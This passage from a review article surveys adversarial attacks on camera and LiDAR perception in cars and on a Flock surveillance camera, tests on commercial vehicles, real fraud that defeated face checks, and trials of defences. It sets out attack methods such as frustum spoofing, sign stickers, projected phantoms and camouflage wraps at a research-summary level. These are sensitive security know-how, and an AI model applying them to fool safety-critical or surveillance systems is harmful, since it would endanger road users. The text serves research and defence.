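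In early fusion, the software adds what the camera recorded at the matching pixel, such as colour or texture, to each LiDAR point before detection. In late fusion, it projects the LiDAR detector's boxes onto the camera image and pairs them with camera boxes that overlap them enough. The usual measure of overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two square boxes of the same size, one shifted sideways by half its width, share a third of that total area, and whether they count as the same object depends on the threshold.

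### Attacks that keep the sensors in agreement

An object's shape affects both where a LiDAR's laser pulses bounce back and how light and shade appear in a camera image. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, searched for shapes that would hide an object from both sensors at once. They had to work around non-differentiable steps in the LiDAR processing, such as grouping points into cells. They 3D-printed the resulting object and recorded it with a real camera and LiDAR to check that the attack still worked. The attack also transferred to other algorithms that combine camera and LiDAR data. A printed object needs no synchronised equipment, so it avoids the main practical difficulty of attacking two sensors.

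Another attack works because a picture doesn't directly record distance. A point 4 metres to the right and 40 metres ahead falls on the same pixel as the one in the example above. All the points that match a car in the picture lie inside a frustum, a wedge of space that widens from the camera. If an attacker adds false LiDAR points elsewhere in the frustum, they still line up with the real car in the picture, so the camera image provides little basis for rejecting them.

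In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested this frustum attack on three LiDAR-only designs and five fusion models. The fusion models combined the sensors at different stages, and the attack compromised every type. It needed only tens of false points and no knowledge of the perception software. However, the attacker must place the points at a suitable distance, which laser experiments have achieved mainly on older LiDARs.

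In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) proposed fooling each sensor separately, with an infrared projection for the camera and false echoes for the LiDAR, so that both report the same non-existent object. They tested the idea without building the equipment, by pasting pictures of cars and pedestrians into 400 recorded street scenes and adding matching LiDAR points 20 to 40 metres ahead. The detector reported the false object in 342 scenes (85.5%), with rates of 88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians.

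This result is weak evidence about fusion. The false data closely imitated real cars and pedestrians, so a detector that works properly should report them as real. Khan and Hasan did not report results for altering only the camera data or only the LiDAR data, so the LiDAR points alone may have been enough. A real attacker would also have to get the infrared image past any filter on the camera and line up the two signals in space and time. If the signals were 50 milliseconds apart, a car travelling at 15 metres a second would have moved 75 centimetres between them.

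### Protection or another weak point

Cao and colleagues note that treating fusion as a defence assumes an attacker can fool only some of a vehicle's sensors. This is reasonable for many attacks, since a flat sticker hardly changes a LiDAR's points and an image projected onto a road has no height. The Camry test gives limited support for independent checks, because the warning that relied on the false lane lines did not sound, while the collision warning sometimes did. Driving tests that run the same attack with fusion switched on and off would give stronger evidence.

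The attacks by Cao and colleagues and by Hallyburton and colleagues show that fusion can fail. They don't show that fusion makes a vehicle easier to attack, since the LiDAR-only designs were also vulnerable to the frustum attack. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a consistency check can create a new weakness. It studies an attack on cars that share sensor data by radio and distrust any car whose reports conflict with the others. Despite its name, the attack is not data poisoning.

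The attacker places a specially shaped object where most of the cars can detect it but one honest car can't. One version has parallel panels that let laser pulses through from one direction and reflect them from another. The honest car correctly reports what its LiDAR recorded, but the others judge its report to be false. On two driving datasets, the attack made the system flag or ignore the targeted car in up to 87.76% of scenarios. Average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, fell by up to 6 percentage points. Liu and colleagues found that making the check for false reports more sensitive also made this attack easier. They recorded prototypes of the objects with a real LiDAR, but the attacker needed white-box knowledge (access to the system's internal details) to design them. Cameras and LiDARs on a single car also view objects from slightly different places, though nobody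 has shown that this attack would work on a single car's sensors.

### Few studies attack fused sensors

Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies. They classed 41 as attacks on sensor input but only six as attacks on fusion, with some studies in both groups. Elsewhere in the review, they count seven papers on fused systems, several of which attack only one sensor. They list only four studies that attack several sensors in a coordinated way. Most of the 48 studies use recorded datasets or simulation.

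The counts and percentages cover only the studies that Khan and colleagues selected, not every attack that researchers have tried. They searched academic databases for terms such as "LiDAR spoofing" and "multi-sensor fusion", then looked through the papers that those studies cited and the later papers that cited them. They kept only peer-reviewed work on road vehicles published from 2019 to 2025, which leaves out the first sticker attacks, research on other robots and companies' private tests.

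Sixteen of the 48 papers propose combining sensors as a defence, often without testing it against the attack they describe. Khan and colleagues say research on sensor fusion is scarce mainly because of practical obstacles. Researchers need synchronised equipment, a closed track and knowledge of both lasers and machine learning, and car makers rarely give them access to commercial fusion software. There may therefore be few successful attacks on fused systems because few people have tried them.

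## Tests on cars and cameras that are on sale

Car makers rarely let researchers examine their software, but researchers can rent a car, put an altered sign in front of it and watch what it does. This tests the maker's own camera, tracker and rules for displaying a sign, which experiments on research models leave out. But researchers can see only the dashboard and the car's movements, so they usually can't tell why an attack failed. The next software update may also change the result.

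### Early demonstrations and the makers' replies

Chen Yan, Wenyuan Xu and Jianhao Liu presented attacks on the sensors of a Tesla Model S at the Def Con hacking conference in 2016. When they aimed radio signals at the radar of the stationary car, the object ahead disappeared from the dashboard display. The radio equipment was expensive. Interfering sound made the ultrasonic parking sensors miss obstacles. Tesla thanked the researchers but said it had not been able to reproduce any real-world case that put drivers at risk.

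In 2019, Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, published tests of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Its researchers had already broken into a Model S's Autopilot computer and studied its software, so they knew far more than an ordinary outsider. With three small stickers on the road, they made the car detect a false lane line and steer towards the oncoming lane. Tesla replied that this was not a realistic concern, because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to do so. The dirty-road attack on OpenPilot tested that argument harder, because to succeed it had to make the car leave its lane before an average driver would react.

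*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. Without knowledge of the car's software, the researchers designed changes to speed-limit signs that a driver would be less likely to notice. They reported that the printed signs consistently fooled the system in real driving.

Researchers at the security company McAfee made a much simpler change in 2020, putting a short strip of black tape on the 3 of a 35 mph sign. Two 2016 Teslas read the limit as 85. When the driver switched on the cruise control, the car began to accelerate towards that speed. The Teslas used a camera system from Mobileye, which supplies many car makers. Mobileye replied that a person might misread the sign too, and that it had not designed the camera for self-driving cars. McAfee also tried a newer Mobileye camera, which read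 the sign correctly.

Also in 2020, Ben Nassi and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University projected images, which they called phantoms, in front of a Tesla Model X and a car with a Mobileye 630 Pro. The Tesla slowed from 18 to 14 miles an hour for a projected pedestrian, although it also had a radar, which a flat image can't fool. It stopped for a stop sign that appeared for about half a second in a video advertisement. Mobileye denied any flaw, since the device had detected a picture of a sign. Tesla declined to comment on the stop-sign result because the researchers had switched on an experimental feature to get it.

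In their replies, Tesla and Mobileye disputed whether the errors mattered with an attentive driver or newer equipment, but they rarely denied that the sensor or software had made them.

### The painted wall

In March 2025, the YouTube presenter Mark Rober drove a Tesla Model Y on Autopilot towards a polystyrene wall painted to look like the road behind it. The Tesla went through the wall, but a second car, fitted with LiDAR, stopped. The painting reproduces the light that an empty road would send to the camera, whereas LiDAR measures the distance to the wall directly. The painting isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense, because nobody searched for a pattern that exploits a trained model.

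Some viewers objected that Rober had used Autopilot instead of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system. Others noticed that Autopilot appeared to switch off a fraction of a second before the impact, though by then the car was too close to stop. Critics also questioned the involvement of Luminar, which made the LiDAR. Kyle Paul, another YouTube presenter, then repeated the test with Full Self-Driving. A Model Y with Tesla's older computer did not stop for his wall, but a Cybertruck with the newer computer and software did. The two presenters' tests show that a result for one Tesla may not apply to another, but they included too few drives to establish how often Autopilot or Full Self-Driving fails.

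### Three published attacks on four cars

Wang and colleagues were the first to compare several published attacks on several production cars. They report that only two earlier studies of hiding or appearing attacks with printed signs had tested a commercial car. Each used a single car model, which one study did not name, and tried each attack once.

The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Under an agreement with the makers, they named five models without saying which one they had not tested. The five are the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Car 1 could recognise stop signs, cars 3 and 4 could recognise speed-limit signs, and car 2 could recognise both.

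The team chose the three hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests: Eykholt and colleagues' stickers and the later SIB and FTE attacks. Nobody had published the code, so they rebuilt all three. The rebuilt stickers worked in 60.5% of attempts, compared with 63.5% in the original paper. The rebuilt SIB attack worked in 84.5%, compared with 60.5% originally, and the rebuilt FTE attack in 98.7%, compared with 98.8%.

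The researchers designed each of the three attacks on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and a 25 mph sign, which gave 12 altered signs. They tested each of the six pairings of attack and surrogate on stop-sign recognition in cars 1 and 2 and speed-limit-sign recognition in cars 2, 3 and 4. With these five targets, there were 30 combinations.

The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. A person drove each car past the sign at 5 miles an hour, starting from about 50 metres away, and repeated every combination three times. An attack on a stop sign succeeded if the dashboard didn't show the sign before the car passed it. The three cars that recognise speed limits show a new limit only when they are halfway past the sign, so an attack on a speed limit sign succeeded if the dashboard didn't show the limit at that point. The researchers did not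 test whether any car would brake.

All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time. The table shows what happened with the altered ones.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Successful drives in this study | Where it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues' stickers | 18.9% | 3 of 30 | Car 2's stop sign, with Faster R-CNN as surrogate |
| SIB | 46.1% | 3 of 30 | Car 2's stop sign, with YOLOv5 as surrogate |
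| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 30 | Nowhere |

Two of the 30 combinations succeeded in all three drives, and the other 28 failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The original results also poorly predicted which attack would work. FTE had the highest transfer rate and had reportedly fooled a commercial car, but it failed on all four cars. The stickers had the lowest transfer rate, but the version designed on Faster R-CNN hid the stop sign from car 2 on all three drives.

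### Why a car may remember a sign

The two averages measure different things, since the original papers mostly counted frames and Wang and colleagues counted drives. This matters because three of the four cars keep a detected sign in memory until they pass it.

In the memory test, car 2 kept showing the stop sign until it had passed the place where the sign had been, and cars 2, 3 and 4 displayed the speed limit when they passed the place where the speed limit sign had been. They did this in every trial, even when Wang and colleagues showed the sign for one second and then hid it for a minute. Car 1 never kept a sign in memory.

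Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and a sticker hides the sign 90% of the time at each chance. The sticker has to work all ten times, so it succeeds in 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of passes. A false sign that fools the car only 10% of the time at each chance has to work just once, so it succeeds in 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of passes.

If all ten chances always had the same outcome instead, the success rates would be the same as for a single chance, 90% for the sticker and 10% for the false sign. The true figures probably lie between these extremes. Memory could also help explain why brief projections are a concern, since a false sign may need to appear only once.

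To apply this to measured attacks, Wang and colleagues divide the approach into *n* equal stretches and measure the share of frames in which the attack hides the sign in each. If these shares are *f*₁ to *f*ₙ, the estimated chance of hiding the sign for the whole drive is

(*f*₁ · *f*₂ · … · *f*ₙ)^(*d*/(*nvt*))

where *d* is the distance at which the model can first detect the sign, *v* is the car's speed and *t* is the time the software needs to detect and store it. The car travels *vt* metres in that time, so *d*/(*vt*) is the number of chances it gets. Dividing by *n* spreads those chances evenly over the stretches.

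The researchers then printed the three attacks again and tested them outdoors, each with full knowledge of the detector.

| Distance from the sign | Stickers | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average share of frames | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
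| Estimated share of drives | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

The stickers hid the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres, but a car with a memory would probably detect it between 5 and 15 metres. That may be too late to brake comfortably. The formula doesn't include braking distance, so an attack can count as a failure even if the car detects the sign only at the last moment.

The estimates in the last row also depend heavily on *t*, which nobody has measured exactly for any car. The one-second displays show only that *t* can be as short as a second. Wang and colleagues averaged over values of *t* from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds from 25 to 35 miles an hour. For the stickers at 35 miles an hour, the formula gives about 20% if the software needs one second and almost zero if it needs 0.05 seconds.

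The attacks hid the sign in 39.1% of frames on average when tested on six detectors that had not been used to design them. The formula converts this to 12.6% of drives, much closer to the result on the four cars. Memory could therefore account for much of the gap between the results in the research papers and those on the products.

Memory for signs can't explain which cars resisted, though. Car 1 had none and still resisted every attack, while car 2 had it and was the only car fooled. Wang and colleagues suggest that car 2's software might be tuned to avoid false alarms, which would make real signs easier to hide, or that its maker might be slow to adopt newer models. They could not check either idea from outside.

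The formula also predicts that false signs should be more dangerous than hidden ones. For the SIB study's two attacks on the same six detectors, it estimates that the hiding attack would succeed in 12.4% of drives and the appearing attack in 64.2%. Attackers would gain little from improving a false-sign attack. One refinement raised the success rate of a false stop sign by 22 percentage points per frame but only from 98.2% to 100% per drive. Wang and colleagues did not show a false sign to any of the four cars, so the formula's prediction is untested on products.

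They also didn't test attacks that make the software read one sign as another, such as McAfee's, in which a 35 was read as an 85. The effect of memory on these attacks depends on which reading the software keeps. If it keeps the first, the attack has to work from far away, but if later readings replace earlier ones, a speed-limit attack has to work close to the sign.

### Slow drives and few runs

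The low test speed probably made the hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles an hour, but 3.2 seconds at 35. Suppose the software gets one chance a second to detect the sign, and a sticker has a 90% chance of hiding it each time. The sticker has to work every time, so it would succeed in about 9% of passes at the lower speed and 71% at the higher one. A false sign would work best on slow cars, because the software has to detect it only once. Wang and colleagues kept to 5 miles an hour because that was the speed limit on the roof.

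Three drives per combination are also few enough for chance to affect the results. An attack that works half the time would fail in all three drives one time in eight. But none of the 30 combinations gave a mixed result, which would be very unlikely if most of the attacks worked about half the time. The outcome seems to depend mainly on which attack is used against which car. Testing each car took more than two hours, and the researchers argue that 30 drives per combination would have taken so long that the sunlight would have changed.

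They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This is too generous, because the figure counts every car sold that year by the five named brands, including the brand they didn't test and the models they didn't drive. If the untested brand is Toyota, the other four account for only about 19%.

The roof had no official signs, so map data couldn't have helped the cars recognise the test signs. On a public road, a car might get the speed limit from map data even if a sticker hides the sign. However, the researchers found no evidence that the brands they tested used anything but the camera to recognise signs. They reported the results to all four makers, including the successful attacks on car 2, but the makers' replies aren't public.

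### A patterned Toyota and a Flock camera

Flock Safety sells roadside licence plate cameras that US police forces use to track vehicles. The company says its system can also identify a vehicle by its make, colour, damage, roof rack and other visible details. In August 2026, Bill Swearingen, founder of the security company SIXCYBER, had a 2009 Toyota Yaris driven past a Flock camera at Def Con. The car was covered in vinyl with a computer-generated pattern. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026), he says the camera recorded the vehicle but its software didn't classify it as a car.

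The pattern came from Swearingen's project noRecognition. According to Bitdefender, a program generated a pattern, tested it against detection software and adjusted it whenever the software still detected the object. Fast Company reports 31.7 million tests, all digital, aimed at confusing 11 computer vision models at once. The approach relies on transfer, meaning that a pattern that works on many models may also work on Flock's.

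TechSpot quoted Swearingen as saying of the test, "We proved it was effective." Bitdefender wrote that the camera's software had logged nothing, though Swearingen had admitted the wheels were a problem. At the time, the evidence was a single public test with no published video. Swearingen also had a commercial interest in the result. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* notes that he was raising money on Kickstarter for patterned clothing and had published little about how the patterns work.

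The video appeared in September and weakened the claim. Donut Media, the car channel that helped wrap the Yaris, showed the camera's software detecting the unwrapped car with more than 90% confidence. Swearingen said that the camera doesn't save a photograph if its confidence is below 75%, so the pattern had to push the score below that level. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the camera still detected the car when only the bodywork was covered, and that at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera missed the car only after the team covered the windows too, which blocked the driver's view.

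Even the final result doesn't show that the pattern itself worked. Covering the windows with plain vinyl might also have lowered the score, because windows help make a car recognizable. The obvious control would be a Yaris wrapped to the same extent in an ordinary bold design. Repeated passes at different times of day, with and without the pattern, would also help separate its effect from chance.

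Other reporting on Flock's hardware suggests why one successful pass is weak evidence. A group of hackers took down a Flock camera and gave its data to Wired and 404 Media. The Blaze's *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera* (2026) summarises the two outlets' findings. When something moves into view, the camera takes roughly 28 to 100 photographs at different exposures. Software on the device looks for vehicles, plates, people and bicycles and crops the images, while Flock's servers identify the plate number and the model. If one detection is enough to save a record, a hiding pattern has to work in every photograph, a difficulty it shares with stickers on stop signs. If the results for each photograph were independent, a pattern that worked in 90% of photographs would escape detection in all 28 only about 5% of the time.

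The camera's detector also makes mistakes without an attacker. It sometimes mistook bumper stickers for licence plates and cropped them, and in one video it did the same with a flag patch on a motorcycle's saddlebag. So if the camera misses a vehicle once, that may be an ordinary error.

No independent group appears to have repeated the Yaris test. Carscoops also mentions the journalist Benn Jordan's licence plate stickers, which target a different step. They are meant to stop software from reading the characters, so the camera could still record the car and its other features.

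Flock doesn't appear to have replied publicly to Swearingen's claim. According to The Blaze, Flock responded to the dismantled camera by saying that removing or tampering with a camera is illegal and that researchers can report vulnerabilities to the company directly.

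## Incidents and use outside research

As of October 2026, no confirmed criminal attack on a vehicle's perception system appears to be on public record. Criminals have deceived software that checks faces and websites, and protesters have blinded cameras, mostly with methods much simpler than the patterns researchers compute.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS separates exercises, mostly by researchers and testers, from incidents. Its first 41 case studies are 30 exercises and 11 incidents. None concerns a vehicle, and only four of the incidents involve deceiving software that interprets images. The case closest to the sticker research is an exercise in which MITRE's own testers designed a patch on a surrogate model with Expectation over Transformation, printed it and used it to make a commercial face identification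 service give the wrong identity.

### Fraud against face checks

The best-known incident is a tax fraud in Shanghai that began in 2018. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* gives the prosecutors' account. The group bought personal information and high-definition photographs on an online black market, then used an app to turn the photographs into videos of faces that nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. A special phone sent these videos to the tax system in place of the camera's picture, and one suspect said the camera never started.

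The group therefore bypassed the camera. The face-comparison software may even have matched the faces correctly, since the video showed the person whose identity they were using. The system wrongly accepted the video as live, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether a trained model made that decision.

The amount the group made is also uncertain. The prosecutors' figure of 500 million yuan ($76.2 million) is the value of the fake invoices, so the group may have made much less. According to ATLAS, two people collected $77 million, and a fact sheet by MITRE (2023) describes losses of that size from an "adversarial attack".

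Another fraudster passed a face check by wearing wigs. He filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California between October 2020 and December 2021 and received at least $3.4 million. The identity company ID.me compared each claimant's selfie with the photograph on an identity document. He used forged driving licences with other people's names and photographs of himself in wigs, and wore the matching wig for each selfie. The system correctly matched the faces, since both pictures showed him, but it also accepted the forged licences. In May 2023 a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

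Local government employees in Wenzhou, China, clocked in for absent colleagues by holding printed masks of the colleagues' faces up to a facial recognition camera, according to the OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025). The OECD's summary is AI-generated and doesn't say whether the system checked for a live face.

ATLAS also lists ProKYC, a tool on sale to criminals that produces fake identity documents and deepfake selfie videos for opening accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges. The entry explains how a buyer could use the tool but doesn't describe a particular theft.

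### Logos altered by hand

In the fourth incident, real attackers clearly fooled a trained model, but with web pages. Phishing sites imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords, and one commercial detector uses several image classifiers to find them. Its logs contained sites whose makers appeared to have altered the brand logos by hand. The altered logos got past the classifier that looks for imitations of known brands, but other parts of the detector still flagged the sites, much as a car can still stop for a stop sign that its sign detector misses in some frames.

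The case comes from "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" (Apruzzese and colleagues, 2022), which compares academic attacks with what attackers do in practice. Nothing in MITRE's account suggests that the phishers had a copy of the classifier or searched for a perturbation.

### Lasers and paint in Hong Kong

During the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, demonstrators shone laser pointers at police officers and cameras. Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported that police arrested a student leader for possessing offensive weapons after he bought ten laser pointers. His student union said he wanted them for stargazing. PetaPixel's *Hong Kong Protester Lasers Are Frying Photographers’ Cameras* (2019) cites a report that protesters were trying to disrupt facial recognition. Some photographers said the beams had damaged their cameras' sensors.

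These accounts show dazzling and damage that may be permanent, but not that a model mistook one face for another. It is unclear whether a model was running, because the police had refused to release information on their use of facial recognition, as Fortune (2019) reported.

Protesters also sprayed paint on the lenses of surveillance cameras, according to the Information Professionals Association's *In Hong Kong Protests, Faces Become Weapons*. Fortune describes cameras smashed or hanging from their wires. Paint blocks a camera's view as well as a laser does, and it stays on the lens after the protester leaves.

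### Military decoys

Armies used dummy tanks and aircraft long before weapons carried cameras, and a good dummy can fool both a person and a trained model. Some aircraft carry lasers that disrupt the infrared sensors of approaching missiles, which doesn't require fooling a model.

In 2023, Russia laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that this makes it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. Her statement is evidence that the tyres could work, but not that any weapon missed because of them. Some weapons compare the camera's view with a stored picture instead of using a trained model, and armed forces rarely publish how their weapons fail.

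### Licence plates and the law

Since 1 October 2025, it has been a misdemeanour in Florida to knowingly put any coating, covering or other material on or around a licence plate that interferes with its legibility, its "detectability" or the ability to record it. The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to offenses involving motor vehicles* (2025) raised the offence from a traffic infraction.

The act also makes it an offence to buy or possess a device for flipping, swapping or obscuring a plate. Making or selling one carries a higher penalty, and using one to help commit a crime or escape arrest is a felony.

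The police in Casselberry, Florida, said the law was aimed at people who obscure their plates or use devices to hide or flip them, according to WOGX's *New Florida license plate law*. Flipping or covering a plate hides the characters from the camera, so the software has nothing to misread. But the police also said the law would help automated systems read plates properly, and its wording seems broad enough to cover a pattern that a person can read through but software can't. The offence of possessing a device applies less clearly to such a pattern, because the act defines a device as manual, electronic or mechanical.

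The Florida ban applies only to material on or around the plate, so it doesn't cover a pattern on the rest of the car, like the one on the Yaris that Swearingen had driven past a Flock camera. Cluley (2026) writes in *An "invisible" car?* that it is not yet clear whether covering the bodywork to fool surveillance software could become an offence.

### Misreadings without an attacker

Cars also misread ordinary scenes. The AI Incident Database's *Tesla's Autopilot Misidentified the Moon as Yellow Stop Light* records a video in which Autopilot mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light, which allegedly made the car keep slowing down. The moon is about half a degree wide in the sky, the same apparent width as a 30-centimetre traffic lamp 33 metres away, so a single image doesn't directly show which one it is. Software can tell them apart by comparing frames, because a real lamp would appear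 larger as the car approached, while the moon would stay the same size.

Levin, in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon*, also cites owners' reports of cars misled by billboards and Burger King signs. The AI Incident Database's *Tesla FSD Misidentified Truck Hauling Traffic Lights as Trail of Traffic Lights* describes a Tesla behind a truck carrying traffic lights. The car correctly recognized the traffic lights but treated them as signals on the road.

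Although nobody arranged these scenes to deceive a car, they show that an object can trigger a false detection without any computed pattern, as a stop sign in a video advertisement did in tests by Nassi and colleagues. They aren't evidence of how often this happens, because owners post striking failures and not uneventful drives.

*Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026) cites a California police department's 2024 analysis, which found that Flock's licence plate readers had misread the plate in 71% of the alerts they sent. The share of all plates misread can be much lower, because most cars don't trigger an alert. For example, if one car in 10,000 is on a police list and the software misreads another 2.5 in 10,000 as matching it, then 2.5 of every 3.5 alerts are wrong, or 71%, even though the software handled almost every car correctly.

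### Why there are so few known attacks

One explanation is that attackers have easier options. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) reviewed cases that others had described as real-world attacks, most of them from ATLAS. They counted an attack as real only if it happened outside academic research and the attacker meant harm, and many cases did not meet both conditions. They also excluded attacks carried out entirely by hand, although the wigs and altered logos suggest that criminals often work that way.

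Raff and colleagues argue that an attacker with full knowledge of a model usually has an easier way to do the same damage. For example, someone who can alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could more easily edit the patient's record. With less knowledge, the attack becomes unreliable. In experiments they cite, attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time when the attacker knew the target imperfectly, compared with 100% with full knowledge.

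A computed pattern may also expose the person using it. One published attack uses a printed patch on a hat to avoid face recognition, but Raff and colleagues point out that anyone who sees the patch can tell the wearer is trying to hide.

The campaign against Flock's cameras in 2026 fits this explanation well. Anderson reports, based on a review of local news, that people have vandalised the cameras in at least 36 US states. They have sawn cameras down, shot at them, stolen them, driven cars into them and covered them in paint. One man in Minnesota blocks a camera's view by holding up a sign taped to a roof rake. Swearingen's pattern, by comparison, took about 31 million tests to develop.

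Vandalism and patterns serve different purposes, however. A broken camera stops recording everybody and soon attracts attention, while a driver who wants to pass unnoticed needs the camera to keep working. The vandalism shows how people choose to disable surveillance, but it is weaker evidence of how someone would cause a crash that looks like an accident.

The other explanation is that some attacks have happened and nobody recognised them. An attack that hides an object from a detector leaves no detection to record. A laser leaves no mark on a road sign, and if it makes a car brake for no visible reason, the braking could look like the result of an ordinary error, such as mistaking the moon for another object. Unless the car saved the camera's pictures and somebody examined them, an investigator would probably blame the software.

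The known incidents are consistent with this too. Fraud leaves false documents and missing money, which give victims a reason to investigate. Researchers discovered the altered logos by studying logs that the detector had kept. MITRE recommends recording the inputs and outputs of AI systems for this reason, but companies that find an attack in their logs may not publish it.

The first explanation has more direct evidence, since the documented offenders chose simpler methods. The second is hard to test, and it would apply better to lasers and projections than to stickers, which stay on the sign for someone to find. Both could be true, with few attacks taking place and some of those going unnoticed.

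The true rate matters because training a model to resist attacks usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues compare the costs with a simple model. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model resistant. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the resistant model handles attacks as well as it handles other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

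(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *p* = 1 − *A* + *z*

which simplifies to *z* = *Ap*. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the resistant model is worth using only if its accuracy is above 94.05%. If one input in a million is an attack, it can lose only about 0.0001 percentage points.

Some errors do more harm than others, though. If a successful attack does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss at one attack in a million rises to about 0.1 percentage points. This matters for vehicles, where an attack could kill someone, while many ordinary errors last a single frame and have no effect. Raff and colleagues accept that the harm can differ by orders of magnitude, and they see governments and banks as likely targets. They also expect attacks on models to become more attractive as companies fix weaknesses that are easier to exploit.

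People can estimate *p* by checking a random sample of a system's inputs, which Raff and colleagues recommend whether or not a company fears an attack. If 3,000 random inputs contain no attack, the true share of attacks among all inputs is probably below 0.1%, at 95% confidence. But to rule out a rate of one in a million, people would have to check about three million inputs, and they could still miss a perturbation too faint to see.

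## Trials of defences

Trials of a defence usually measure the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs and its accuracy under attack. Ordinary accuracy is easy to measure, but accuracy under attack depends on the attacker's skill, and almost any defence looks good against a weak attack. A defender also has to show that no method of attack works, because an attacker needs only one that does.

The fairest trial of a defence is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows how the defence works. The defence's designers usually carry out this trial themselves, and they have an interest in the attack failing.

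### Defences that hid the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. All nine were supposed to withstand white-box attacks, though none came with a mathematical guarantee. Seven worked by hiding the gradient that attackers follow to find a harmful change. Small changes to ordinary images could still fool these models, but the standard search could no longer find those changes.

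A defence might round every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the classifier receives the picture. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the measured gradient is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. But rounding hardly alters the picture, so the attacker can calculate the classifier's gradient at the rounded picture and use it to change the original. Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the search still finds a change that causes a misclassification.

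Some of the defences altered the input at random. Athalye and colleagues attacked these by averaging the gradient over many random draws, much as Expectation over Transformation averages over viewing angles.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested nine defences against altered images. Seven of them hid the gradients that attackers use to make such images. The paper's attacks broke six of these completely, cutting accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and one partly. Of the two defences that didn't hide their gradients, the stronger was Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

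Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a test is too weak. An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, because the attacker could swap in a different picture. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the attack. A test is also suspect if a one-step attack beats a many-step one, or if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, since an attacker with full knowledge can do everything an outsider can.

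By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, compared with almost none in 2017 and a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen of these defences and got past every one. Most gave no protection. One of the thirteen still hid its gradient on purpose, by keeping only the strongest signals in each layer of the network and setting the rest to zero. A slight change to the picture changes which signals are kept, so the network's output changes abruptly and the gradient is useless.

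Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Many developers had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Some had combined their defence with adversarial training, which doesn't teach a model to resist strong attacks if it trains only against weak ones. Many of these combinations resisted attacks less well than adversarial training alone.

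### What newer evaluations found

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs an attack designed for it. But comparing hundreds of models requires a standard test. The usual compromise is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that AutoAttack's developers retested more than 50 defended models and found that many of the original scores were more than ten percentage points too high.

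A fixed test also misses some weaknesses. Some recent defences add extra outputs, or dummy classes, to a classifier. An attack on a picture of a stop sign pushes it into a dummy class and then ends, because the label is no longer "stop sign". The defence converts the dummy class back to "stop sign", so the attack fails, although a longer search might have found a harmful label. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) argues that AutoAttack severely overrates such defences for this reason.

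Other defences protect models that outsiders can only query. They alter the confidence scores that the model returns but leave its predicted label unchanged, which misleads an attacker who uses the scores to judge whether a change to the input is helping. In *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), adaptive attacks got past even the leading defences of this type.

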